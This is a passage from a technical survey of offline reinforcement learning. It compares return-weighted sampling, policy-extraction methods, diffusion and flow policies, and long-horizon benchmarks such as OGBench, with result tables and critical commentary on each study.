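Keeping the top 10% of trajectories by return fails on Walker2d even when 10% of the data come from an expert, probably because a random walker falls over after a few steps, so the random data consist of a huge number of very short trajectories. The published spread of returns implies that only about 0.2% of the trajectories in that log come from the expert, so the top 10% is still mostly random. HalfCheetah attempts can't end early in a fall, which explains why the filter works there once the expert share reaches 10%. Return weighting avoids this problem because it has no cut-off. When the expert share is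 1%, it fails on both robots even though nearly all of its samples come from the expert, probably because there is too little expert data to copy.

Weighted sampling also substantially improved CQL, IQL and TD3+BC when good data made up 1% to 10% of the log. Averaged over the robots, these methods needed only 5% to 10% good data to match their own results on full expert datasets. At 50%, uniform sampling already worked fairly well, so there was less to gain. On mixed logs, a weighted method had a better than 70% chance of beating its uniform counterpart in a randomly chosen run. On 30 ordinary D4RL datasets, the chance was about 50%, so weighting generally neither helped nor hurt. With the same weighting, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC still outperformed cloning on those datasets, so value learning contributed more than the choice of trajectories.

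The AntMaze scores help show whether CQL had stitched journeys together or only selected which ones to follow, which the original D4RL results left open. Return-weighted cloning reached the goal in 21% of attempts on antmaze-medium-play and 13% on antmaze-large-play, while ordinary cloning never succeeded on either. The logs therefore seem to contain some journeys worth copying whole. Copying them could account for most of CQL's original score of 15.8 in the large maze, but not for its 61.2 in the medium one.

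*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, another 2023 study, found that CQL's performance on the medium AntMaze fell significantly as trajectories that reached the target became rarer. It also warns against borrowing prioritized replay from online learning, which samples transitions with large Bellman errors more often. This also changes the effective behaviour policy, but regardless of whether the behaviour was good.

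Return weighting has the same weakness as return conditioning when outcomes are random. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this with a gamble like the one above, where selecting the lucky wins makes an action worth 0.5 appear to return 1. They also tested weighted CQL on three simple control tasks in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time, and it still beat uniform sampling. This is a fairly gentle test, because the noise affects good and bad policies alike and none of the tasks was built to include a gamble like this.

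The method also needs complete trajectories that begin in the usual starting states, and it gives no credit for a good stretch within a failed attempt. Weighting individual transitions by a density ratio would avoid both problems. The ratio compares how often a better policy would visit a state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the log. In the task with ten junctions, these weights would favour every correct turn, including those from attempts that went wrong later. But the learner first has to estimate which state-action pairs a better policy would visit, which is much harder than adding up rewards.

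### Measuring the quality of a log

Hong and colleagues propose using the positive-sided variance of the returns to judge, before training, whether a log should be reweighted. This is the average of (G − mean)², where G is a trajectory's return and trajectories below the mean count as zero. The average return is not enough, because a log of uniformly mediocre attempts can have the same average as one with a few excellent attempts. If a share p of the trajectories earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the positive-sided variance is p(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/3.

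Among logs with similar average returns, those with a higher positive-sided variance gained more from weighting. But this variance alone can be a poor predictor of the gain. For Walker2d, return weighting raised cloning's score by 37 points on the medium-replay log, which has a positive-sided variance of 0.030, and by 100 points on the mixture with 5% expert data, where the variance is only 0.0013. Very rare good attempts barely affect the variance, even though they are the most useful data for a learner that can find them.

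Xi and colleagues turned their bound on extrapolation error into a measure of how evenly a log covers the available actions. The measure sums 1/√β(a|s) over the actions in each state, then averages over states. A 90/10 split between two actions gives a higher value than an even split, although they describe a high value as a sign of randomness. They also found that BCQ did poorly on logs with low average returns, and that selecting high-return data before training improved its results.

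Selecting too strictly for quality can hurt offline learning. When Hong and colleagues compared their datasets, a higher average return generally went with better learning, but performance fell beyond a certain point. They suspect that the highest-return logs cover too few states and actions. Kumar and colleagues' robot-arm results fit this explanation, since CQL learned far more from the noisy expert's log than from the clean one.

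## 2022–2026: getting a policy out of a learned value function

A Q-function scores every action, and policy extraction turns those scores into a policy. For several years, most researchers treated this step as a detail. IQL, for example, introduced a new way to learn the value function but extracted the policy with an existing form of weighted behavioural cloning.

In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022) trained TD3+BC, CQL, COMBO and IQL on nine D4RL locomotion datasets. They then compared how each agent's Q-function ranked a set of sampled actions with the ranking from a near-optimal agent trained online. On halfcheetah-medium, COMBO had the highest score (54.6), but its rankings had almost no correlation with the reference (0.01). TD3+BC scored 48.9 with a correlation of 0.13. By this measure, a better agent can have a worse value function. The measure is harsh,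 though, since no agent's correlation exceeded 0.16 on any dataset, and the reference was itself a learned estimate.

Their follow-up experiment is more convincing. They kept IQL's method of value learning but replaced its weighted cloning with an actor trained to increase Q directly, subject to a KL penalty for diverging from the logged behaviour. Scores rose on all nine datasets, bringing the total from 690 to 759, with hopper-medium contributing 27 of the 69 points. IQL's critic evidently contained useful information that the policy had not learned through weighted cloning.

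### Value data and policy data

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) examined the question on a much larger scale. An offline agent can underperform because its value estimates are wrong, because policy extraction makes poor use of them, or because the policy acts badly in states missing from the log.

To test value learning and policy extraction separately, they used only methods whose critic does not depend on the learned policy: one-step SARSA, IQL and, for some goal-reaching tasks, contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish states that followed an action from randomly chosen states. This let them train one value function and extract policies from it in several ways. They also varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy independently. If the score rises with more policy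 data but not with more value data, the value function is not what limits performance.

They compared three ways of extracting a policy:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the weighted cloning that IQL uses.
- Behaviour-regularized policy gradient, which maximizes Q(s, π(s)) + α log π(a|s) over logged pairs. This is nearly the actor objective of TD3+BC, applied to a critic that has already been trained.
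- Action selection, which draws N actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

The study took 15,488 training runs, covering eight environments, two value methods in each, and eight random seeds for every combination of data sizes. The scores below are averages over all the data sizes.

| Log and value method | AWR | Policy gradient | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
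| exorl-walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| exorl-walker, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| exorl-cheetah, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| d4rl-hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| antmaze-large, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| antmaze-large, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gc-roboverse, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Policy gradient matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, if its 52 against AWR's 53 on Hopper counts as a tie. The exception was gc-roboverse, in which a robot arm rearranges objects to match a target image.

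The exorl-walker log comes from agents that explored without attempting the task, so its data is very varied but mostly poor. With AWR, replacing IQL's value function with SARSA's changed the score by only 5 points. Keeping IQL's value function and changing the extraction method added 92 points. Extraction mattered more than value learning in most of these environments, but not in the large AntMaze, where rewards are rare and the route is long. No extraction method worked with SARSA's values there, which fits the earlier argument that one-step values fade over a long series of decisions.

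Park and colleagues chose the best extraction setting for each combination of data sizes by running the policies in the simulator, so the scores are higher than someone with only logged data could expect. The comparison also covers only continuous actions. When there are only a few discrete actions, the program can take the one with the highest Q-value and needs no separate policy.

### Why weighted regression falls behind

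Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness. The simplest is that AWR fits the policy to a weighted average of logged actions, so its typical action stays inside their convex hull, the region they enclose. Suppose the log for some state contains throttle settings of 0.2 and 0.4, and the critic's estimates keep rising up to 0.5. AWR's typical action can reach at most 0.4. A policy gradient follows the slope of Q and may settle at 0.45, if the cloning term allows it. On exorl-walker, the actions from AWR policies clustered near zero, while those from policy gradient spread much further.

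AWR also learns mostly from a few samples. Its weights grow exponentially with advantage, so a logged action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². If one transition in a batch of 1,000 has the higher weight and the rest have the lower, it accounts for 75% of the total weight. On 100,000 transitions from a large AntMaze, AWR with a strong preference for high advantages overfitted severely. Its loss kept improving on the training data but got worse on held-out data. Policy gradient avoids this problem because it uses every logged state equally.

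The remaining reason is that AWR's weights are always positive. A bad action gets a small weight, but training still raises its probability. This would not matter if the log contained many actions for each state, because raising the probability of the better ones would lower that of the bad one. In continuous problems, however, almost every logged state is unique, so a bad action may be the only one logged for its state. A flexible enough network can then memorize every logged action, good or bad, which amounts to ordinary cloning.

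In the goal-reaching AntMaze, extra value data did little for AWR at any strength of the cloning term. For policy gradient, policy data mattered most when the cloning term was strong, and value data mattered most when it was weak. An intermediate strength did well throughout, even with 100,000 transitions.

Park and colleagues conclude that practitioners should always prefer policy gradient to weighted cloning. That is stronger than their results justify, because policy gradient's freedom to leave the hull of logged actions also exposes the policy to extrapolation error. If the logged throttles are 0.2 and 0.4, then 0.45 is a sensible guess but 0.9 is not, and only the cloning term discourages the policy from choosing 0.9 over 0.45.

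### States the log does not contain

Most of the methods in earlier sections guard against unlogged actions. Park and colleagues tested how much unfamiliar states matter by training IQL offline on six D4RL tasks (two AntMazes, a kitchen task and three robot-hand tasks) and then continuing its training online. As the policy improved, they measured the squared distance between its actions and an expert's in three sets of states: those in the training log, held-out states from the same log, and states the policy reached when it acted.

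In many of the tasks, the error on both sets of logged states stayed flat during online training. Only the error on states that the policy reached fell, and this error was the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues infer that current methods may already learn a policy close to the best possible on the logged states, and that the score depends mainly on how the policy acts in other states.

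However, an error that stays flat can still be large. The online data came from the states that the policy visited, so we would expect the improvement to appear there. The policies also all used AWR, and distance from an expert is misleading where several actions work equally well. The finding that behaviour in visited states predicts the score seems solid, but the claim that nothing is left to gain in the logged states is less so.

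Another of their experiments isolates the effect better because it involves no value function. They cloned a goal-reaching policy in the large AntMaze twice, once with the robot's ordinary x and y coordinates and once with each coordinate re-encoded as 32 smooth step functions. The two encodings carry the same information, and the clones were almost equally accurate on logged states. But the clone with re-encoded coordinates was more accurate in the states it reached and performed substantially better.

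If unfamiliar states are the problem, a more varied log should help, even if the variety comes from mistakes. Park and colleagues tested this by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while collecting data for AntMaze and pen twirling. More noise made the logged actions worse but generally improved performance. Similarly, in the earlier robot-arm experiments, CQL learned far more from a noisy expert than from a clean one. They advise favouring coverage over quality when collecting a log, particularly around the states that a good policy would visit. This advice depends on extracting the policy well, since AWR gained little from better value functions with small AntMaze logs.

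For a log that already exists, they propose two remedies at test time. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) takes the policy's action and moves it a little way up the slope of the critic:

a ← a + β · ∇Q(s, a)

where the gradient is with respect to the action. This takes one extra line of code and no retraining. The alternative, test-time training, keeps updating the policy on the states it meets. It raises Q in those states, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original offline policy, and leaves the critic fixed.

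Both remedies beat plain IQL on many of the eight tasks in the comparison, often by a wide margin, but it is unclear whether better behaviour in unfamiliar states was the cause. The IQL policies were trained with AWR, which does not use the critic's gradient, so adding a step along that gradient could also explain the gains. OPEX also needs its step size β tuned, and the values used ranged from 0.0003 in the kitchen environment to 1 on the ExORL tasks. Test-time training is not strictly offline, because it learns from newly visited states, although it uses no new rewards.

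### One bell curve for many behaviours

All of these comparisons used policies that output a single Gaussian (a bell curve). When a mixed-quality log contains several distinct ways of acting in the same state, a Gaussian averages over them, as BEAR's model did with left and right steering in the earlier example. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) point out in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* that the Gaussian usually also has an independent spread for each action dimension. Such a Gaussian cannot represent a rule such as "turn the wrist only when the fingers close".

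Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) built a small test of this problem in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their log contains 10,000 two-dimensional actions in four tight clusters, centred at (0, 0.8), (0.8, 0), (0, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction. The best-fitting single Gaussian is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of about 0.57 in each direction. Its most likely action is therefore far from any in the log, 16 cluster standard deviations from the centre of each cluster.

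This harms policy improvement as well as cloning, because a penalty for leaving the behaviour policy can be no more accurate than the model of that policy. When Wang and colleagues gave the four clusters different rewards, TD3+BC did not settle on the best cluster. BCQ put most of its actions at four diagonal points between clusters, and BEAR's actions looked random.

Their own method, Diffusion-QL, represents the policy with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, the program adds a random amount of noise ε to a logged action, and the network learns to predict the noise from the result. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of several steps. Different starting noise can lead to different clusters. The policy minimizes

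average ‖ε − predicted ε‖² − α · average Q(s, a⁰)

where a⁰ is the finished action. The first term is cloning and the second favours high values, as in TD3+BC, and α adapts to the scale of the Q-values in the same way. On the four clusters, Diffusion-QL found the best one.

These are the average scores that Wang and colleagues reported on D4RL:

| Tasks | Cloning | CQL | IQL | Diffusion-QL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
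| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 51.9 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| AntMaze (6) | 16.7 | 50.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 |
| Pen twirling (2) | 32.1 | 31.2 | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Kitchen (3) | 38.4 | 48.2 | 53.3 | 69.0 |

The scores for the other methods came from earlier papers, so differences in code and tuning may explain part of the gap. The AntMaze lead is also uncertain because the standard errors are 7 to 11 points in the medium and large mazes. In Diffusion-QL's favour, its designers picked the final checkpoint using only the cloning loss, without test runs.

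In an ablation on the three medium-expert datasets, Wang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with the variational autoencoder that BCQ uses. When the policy chose among sampled actions, as BCQ does, the average score barely changed (106.0 with diffusion and 105.1 with the autoencoder). When it followed the critic's gradient, the average was 106.9 with diffusion and 76.6 with the autoencoder. An accurate model of the log seems to matter most when nothing else keeps the gradient from moving the policy away from logged actions. The 76.6 is noisy, though, because results varied enormously across the Walker2d runs.

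### Sampling first, choosing afterwards

IQL has a related problem that a better critic would not solve. Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *IDQL* that IQL's value function corresponds to the behaviour policy with each action's probability weighted by τ if its Q-value is above V, and by 1 − τ if it is below.

In the three-action example with τ = 0.9, the share for going right becomes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the share for going left becomes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After rescaling, this implicit policy goes right 69% of the time and earns 7.54 on average, which is exactly the V that IQL learns. The implicit policy can have as many peaks as the logged actions do, but IQL then uses AWR to fit a single bell curve to it. The critic's training doesn't use the extracted policy, so it can't correct for the poor fit.

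IDQL (implicit diffusion Q-learning) instead trains a diffusion model to imitate the logged actions, without using values. At run time it samples N actions from this model and uses the critic to choose one. Choosing at random with the implicit policy's weights would reproduce that policy, but Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that taking the action with the highest Q-value worked better. IDQL outperformed earlier methods on D4RL, including other diffusion methods, with little tuning between groups of tasks. Training the diffusion model with AWR's weights did not help, which supports the explanation that a flexible network can raise the probability of every logged action whatever its weight.

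The main practical drawback of diffusion policies is that they are slow. According to Nahim and colleagues, diffusion policies for control often need between 5 and 100 network evaluations per action, while a Gaussian policy needs one. Diffusion-QL used only five steps, but training still has to backpropagate the critic's gradient through every step, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

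### Flow Q-learning

Flow matching is a simpler way to generate varied actions. Each training example combines random noise x⁰, a logged action a and a random time t between 0 and 1 into the point (1 − t)x⁰ + ta, which lies on the straight line from the noise to the action. A network learns to predict the line's direction, a − x⁰, from that point, the time and the state. To act, the program starts at random noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

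According to *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, flow policies still need several steps because the learned paths curve. In the left/right example, the action is left (−0.5) in 80% of the log and right (+0.5) in the rest. At time 0, the noise carries no information about which action lies at the other end of the line, so the best prediction is the average action minus the noise. A single full step therefore lands on −0.3 from any starting point, the same error as with a bell curve. With many small steps, the path bends towards one action or the other.

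Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, get around this with two policies. They train a flow policy purely by cloning. A second network, μ, maps the state and the noise z straight to an action, and minimizes

average of [ −Q(s, μ(s, z)) + α‖μ(s, z) − flow(s, z)‖² ]

where flow(s, z) is the action that the multi-step flow reaches from the same noise. The second network can still produce both left and right, because different values of z have different targets. The critic's gradient passes through one step only and never touches the flow policy. At run time the program discards the flow and uses μ alone.

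Another advantage of the squared term over a KL penalty is that it limits how far an action moves. It penalizes a large change in steering angle much more than a small one, whereas KL divergence in principle doesn't depend on distance. The term is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies. Park, Li and Levine tested the method on 73 tasks from D4RL and OGBench, a newer benchmark of goal-reaching tasks. It often did much better than bell-curve and diffusion policies, especially on complex tasks with several distinct kinds of logged action.

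Later work has concentrated on generating good actions in one step. *GoldenStart* (Zhang, Sun and Xiong, 2026) keeps the two policies but changes the starting noise. For each state, it generates several actions with the flow policy, finds the noise that led to the highest Q-value, and trains a small model to produce similar noise. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) learns to transform short stretches of poor trajectories into better ones, and averages 90.9 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. Diffusion-QL averaged 88.0 on the same nine four years earlier, so these datasets are no longer very useful for comparing such methods.

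### Should the critic train the policy at all?

Flow Q-learning uses the critic's gradient, as advised earlier. In August 2026, Lin, Shan and colleagues argued in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the policy should instead only clone the logged actions, and the critic should only choose among the actions the cloned policy proposes. IDQL already worked this way, but they present the approach as a general principle and test it with several critics.

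One of their arguments is that offline training has no new data to correct the critic's errors, which the actor and the critic amplify in the feedback loop described earlier. They therefore see little reason to keep training the actor this way. As evidence, they trained three diffusion policies from the same starting weights on a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball. They marked a region that holds about 95% of a clone's actions. The clone put 6.8% of its actions outside the region, compared with 16.8% for a policy trained with a TD3-style gradient and 31.3% for one trained with advantage weights.

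These figures show that the critic moved the policies away from the logged data, as intended, but not that the moves were mistakes. The argument also cannot explain the gains with IQL, whose critic never evaluates the actor's actions and so has no such loop.

The other argument concerns the trade-off between staying within the log's support and choosing high-value actions. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of CQL's penalty on a task with two cubes. The policy stayed closest to the log at a strength of 2 but succeeded most often at 10, and performance fell at higher strengths. This result comes from one task, but it agrees with the earlier examples in which no single penalty strength worked everywhere.

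With selection, the trade-off depends on N, the number of proposals. In the earlier three-action example, say a clone proposes left 80% of the time, right 19.9% and up 0.1%, and the critic wrongly values up at 12. With one proposal, the policy earns 3.6. With 16 it earns 9.6, because right almost always appears among the proposals and up rarely does. With 1,000, up appears among them 63% of the time and the policy earns only 3.7. The advantage over a penalty is that a user can change N without retraining anything.

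### What the selection experiments showed

Lin and colleagues tested 30 goal-reaching tasks in six OGBench environments, with flow policies as the clones. Using IQL's critic to select among the clone's proposals raised the average success rate from 47.9% to 68.5%. Almost half of this gain came from one environment, a button puzzle, where success rose from 28% to 84%. Plain Q-learning, which has no protection against extrapolation error, averaged about 61% when used only to rank the clone's proposals.

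A third critic, transitive reinforcement learning (TRL), gives a more direct test of the advice to use a policy gradient, because its original actor already follows the critic's gradient. Selection raised the average from about 51% to 57% but made no difference in two of the six environments. This gain over a policy gradient was much smaller than the IQL result suggests.

Success rates for different numbers of proposals, all with IQL critics, help to explain the gains:

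| Proposals (N) | Two cubes, clone | Puzzle, clone | Puzzle, critic-trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 32.0 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 77.1 | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 64.9 |
| 16 | 68.8 | 78.2 | 68.9 |
| 32 | 62.4 | 76.4 | 66.2 |

On the cube task, using the critic to choose the better of two proposals at each step raised success from 5% to 69%. Picking at random among 32 proposals did no better than ordinary cloning, so the gain came from the critic's ranking. Success fell as N, the number of proposals, rose above two, as in the three-action example.

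Most of the improvement on the puzzle task came from selection, which means choosing among several actions at run time. Adding selection to a policy that the critic had already trained raised success from 32.0% to 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Replacing that policy with one trained purely by cloning raised the best result only to 78.2%, a gain smaller than that standard deviation. The evidence for decoupling, the idea that the critic should never train the policy, is therefore much weaker.

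The main comparison also favours selection, because Lin and colleagues chose N for the IQL and TRL critics separately for each task, using the average success of the same five seeds that they report. Contrastive reinforcement learning, a conventional method in which the critic trains an actor, beat the best selection method in two environments, by 88% to 49% in the large AntMaze and by 69% to 61% in the humanoid maze. It reached only 0.2% on the puzzle.

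The disagreement with Park and colleagues is smaller than it looks, since both studies find that the usual ways of extracting a policy fail to use much of what the critic has learned. In the 2024 study, policy gradient beat selection in most settings, but the candidate actions came from a single Gaussian, which would put selection at a disadvantage on a log with several kinds of behaviour. The studies also used different logs. On exorl-walker, selection scored 140 and policy gradient 191. Exploring agents had produced that log by varying their actions without trying to do the task, so the best action was probably rare or missing in most states.

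Selection runs quickly because the program can generate and score the proposals in parallel. On the cube task, each decision took less than 0.53 milliseconds, compared with 0.31 for the clone alone. Selection also suits large pretrained robot policies, because one policy can serve many tasks with a small critic for each. But it can only choose actions that the clone proposes, and like BCQ it works less well when good actions are rare in the log. In the throttle example, a clone that reproduces only 0.2 and 0.4 will never propose 0.45, however highly the critic scores it.

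## 2024–2026: long tasks and larger logs

The best methods now average about 90 on D4RL's nine locomotion datasets, but these datasets are a poor test of long-range decisions. The running robot earns reward at every step, and a bad action usually reduces its reward within a stride or two. A critic can therefore rank actions well without propagating value back through hundreds of decisions. AntMaze requires more of this propagation, but its longest D4RL route takes only about 400 steps, and each dataset tests a single fixed start and goal.

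### OGBench

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench* to test longer and more varied tasks. Its 85 datasets contain no rewards. Instead, the policy receives a goal state as an extra input and has to reach it in as few steps as possible. The training program picks states from the log as practice goals and assigns a reward for reaching them. Each environment has five test goals, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

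In the maze tasks, a point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid has to reach a given location, and the longest humanoid route takes about 3,000 steps. In other tasks, a robot arm rearranges up to four cubes or solves the "Lights Out" puzzle, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. The hardest puzzle can take more than 20 presses. The arm's "play" logs come from scripts that move random cubes or press random buttons. The mazes have three main kinds of log:

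- "Navigate" logs come from a noisy expert that walks from one random goal to the next.
- "Stitch" logs contain only short trips of at most four maze cells, so a test route can require joining up to eight of them.
- "Explore" logs come from a walking policy that gets a new random direction every 10 steps, with a lot of added noise. They cover the maze well but contain hardly any purposeful movement.

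The table lists some of the reference results. Quasimetric learning estimates distances between states, constrained to satisfy the triangle inequality. Hierarchical IQL trains one policy to choose nearby subgoals and another to reach them.

| Dataset | Cloning | IQL | Quasimetric | Contrastive | Hierarchical IQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| antmaze-large-navigate | 24 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
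| antmaze-large-stitch | 3 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| antmaze-large-explore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| humanoidmaze-giant-navigate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| cube-single-play | 6 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| cube-quadruple-play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| puzzle-3x3-play | 2 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

Contrastive learning estimates the behaviour policy's values, so it has no direct way to combine trajectories, and its score falls from 83 to 11 when the logged trajectories are short. IQL can combine them in principle, but its score also falls, from 34 to 7. The rankings also depend on the test goals. On D4RL's large AntMaze datasets, IQL scored 55–64 and quasimetric learning scored 37–38. In the same maze with OGBench's log and five goals, quasimetric learning scored 75 and IQL scored 34.

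Noise in the log can help a great deal. When Park and colleagues removed the noise from a scripted expert's actions in the single-cube task, success fell from 99% to 6%. But the explore results suggest that broad coverage helps most when the noise is added to competent behaviour.

### A thousand times more data

The low scores on the hardest tasks could mean the logs were too small. Park, Frans and colleagues tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), using logs of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. The tasks were the giant humanoid maze, puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and a new task with eight cubes. To remove other difficulties, they gave the policy exact positions instead of images and dropped test goals that might require unusual generalisation.

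More data barely helped the standard methods. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC (a version of TD3+BC built on SAC) scored 17% with a million transitions and 16% with a billion, while IQL went from 8% to 19%. These scores are averages over five goals. With a billion transitions, both methods usually reached the easiest goal and never reached the other four. On the eight-cube task, cloning, IQL, contrastive learning and SAC+BC all scored 0 at every log size.

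Data from the same scripts was enough for versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, where these methods generally improved with more data. The harder versions remained unsolved with networks of up to 591 million parameters and with ten Q-networks instead of two. Flow policies didn't solve them either, so the main obstacle was not that a single bell curve averages different actions together. Training five times longer helped in the humanoid maze but not much elsewhere.

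### Errors that build up over the task

The one-step error recursion described earlier implies that a small error at each backup can become a large one over a long chain. To isolate this effect, Park and colleagues used a "combination lock" with up to 4,096 states in a row. Each state has two actions: the correct one moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The log covered both actions in every state, so extrapolation error could not affect the result.

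They compared ordinary DQN with a version whose targets span 64 steps. The general n-step target is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, π(sₙ))

Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. The errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates gave little or no improvement. This is strong evidence that learned values can be badly wrong despite a low training loss, even when the log covers everything.

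In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) state that a value estimate for a route of H steps depends on a chain of ⌈H/n⌉ − 1 further estimates, where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Task | Steps | Chain with one-step targets | Chain with n-step targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combination lock | 4,096 | 4,095 | 63 (n = 64) |
| Giant humanoid maze | 3,000 | 2,999 | 59 (n = 50) |
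| Hardest puzzle | 800 | 799 | 31 (n = 25) |

Using n-step targets can greatly reduce bias. If every backup adds the same inflation b, the total inflation in a very long task approaches γⁿb/(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.999, the value used in the robot experiments, the total is 999b for one-step targets and about 19.5b for 50-step targets.

### The cost of a longer target in a mixed log

Longer targets can undervalue an action because of what the behaviour policy did next, a problem that matters most for mixed-quality logs. The n rewards in the target come from the log, so if the later actions were poor, the target is too low, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

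In the earlier choice between stopping for a reward of 5 and continuing, a two-step target gives continuing a value of 3.24 instead of 9, so the learner stops, as it did with SARSA.

The task with ten junctions shows how this bias grows. Suppose getting through all ten earns 1, any wrong turn earns 0, and there is no discounting. The true value of turning correctly at the first junction is then 1. The last two columns give the value that the targets assign to that turn if the logged attempts turn correctly 50% or 95% of the time at each junction.

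| Junctions per target | Length of chain | Log correct 50% of the time | Log correct 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.63 |

A long target does moderate harm when the log is mostly competent, but it nearly erases the value of a good decision when the log is not. The combination-lock experiment avoided this problem because its 64-step segments contained either only right actions or only wrong ones, so a logged mistake never followed a good first move. OGBench's play scripts are also fairly competent over short stretches, even though their goals are random. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that shortening the horizon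 can make it impossible to identify the best policy.

### Multi-step targets and hierarchies

On the large OGBench logs, the benefit of a shorter chain usually outweighed this bias. Park and colleagues added multi-step targets to SAC+BC and also tested hierarchical policies. These shorten the policy's horizon, which makes its task easier because it can choose an action for a subgoal 50 steps away instead of a goal 3,000 steps away.

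Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both. A flow policy cloned from the log proposes 32 subgoals, a critic trained with multi-step SARSA picks the best, and a second cloned policy chooses actions to reach it. These are the success rates at the end of training:

| Method | 20 buttons, 1 million | 20 buttons, 10 million | 20 buttons, 1 billion | 24 buttons, 1 billion | Eight cubes, 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
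| IQL | 8 | 20 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| SAC+BC | 17 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| SAC+BC, multi-step | 0 | 40 | 71 | 36 | 0 |
| Hierarchical cloning | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| Hierarchical IQL | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| SHARSA | 0 | 95 | 96 | 71 | 21 |

The comparison between the two versions of SAC+BC is the most informative, because they have the same networks and differ mainly in the length of the target. The multi-step version raised success on the 20-button puzzle from 16% to 71% with a billion transitions, but scored 0 with only a million. The researchers tuned each method on the billion-transition logs, so the failure may come partly from settings that don't suit a small log.

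On the eight-cube task, by contrast, better values don't seem to be enough. Multi-step targets achieved nothing without a hierarchy, and hierarchical cloning, which learns no values, did at least as well as SHARSA. SHARSA's score also fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion.

SARSA fails in D4RL's larger mazes but works here, partly because the critic only has to compare subgoals, with far fewer backups between them. Replacing SARSA with IQL inside SHARSA did not improve its results.

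### Action chunking

Action chunking shortens the chain without mixing the value of a good action with the mistakes that follow it in the log. The critic takes a whole sequence of actions as input, so "continue, then right" and "continue, then left" have separate values. In the example these are 9 and 1.8, and the learner can choose the better sequence.

Good sequences are rarer than good actions, though. If each logged turn has an independent 50% chance of being right, only one five-turn sequence in 32 is entirely right. There are also many more possible sequences than single actions, so an actor has more opportunities to exploit the critic's errors. And a fixed sequence can't respond to a random event halfway through.

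*DEAS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the exploitation problem by training the critic on action sequences with IQL's asymmetric loss, so that the critic never evaluates sequences proposed by the actor. The experiments use versions of OGBench with one fixed goal and ordinary rewards. The table compares DEAS with flow Q-learning (FQL), a multi-step version of FQL, and Q-chunking, which gives FQL action sequences but still has the critic evaluate sequences the actor proposes.

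| Task and log size | FQL | Multi-step FQL | Q-chunking | DEAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene, 1 million | 50 | 36 | 73 | 76 |
| Two cubes, 1 million | 14 | 4 | 41 | 48 |
| 9 buttons, 1 million | 44 | 36 | 62 | 91 |
| Three cubes, 10 million | 10 | 23 | 83 | 82 |
| 16 buttons, 10 million | 32 | 19 | 69 | 82 |
| Four cubes, 100 million | 17 | 36 | 45 | 64 |

Multi-step FQL did worse than FQL on four of the six groups, even though its targets spanned only four or eight steps. Chunks of the same length raised the average from 28% to 62%, and the separate critic raised it to 74%. One would expect this pattern if the logged actions included in multi-step targets bias them, although the experiment doesn't measure that bias directly.

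Chunking does not always help. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), contrastive learning scored 0 on OGBench's standard four-cube logs both with and without three-action chunks.

### The best scores in late 2026

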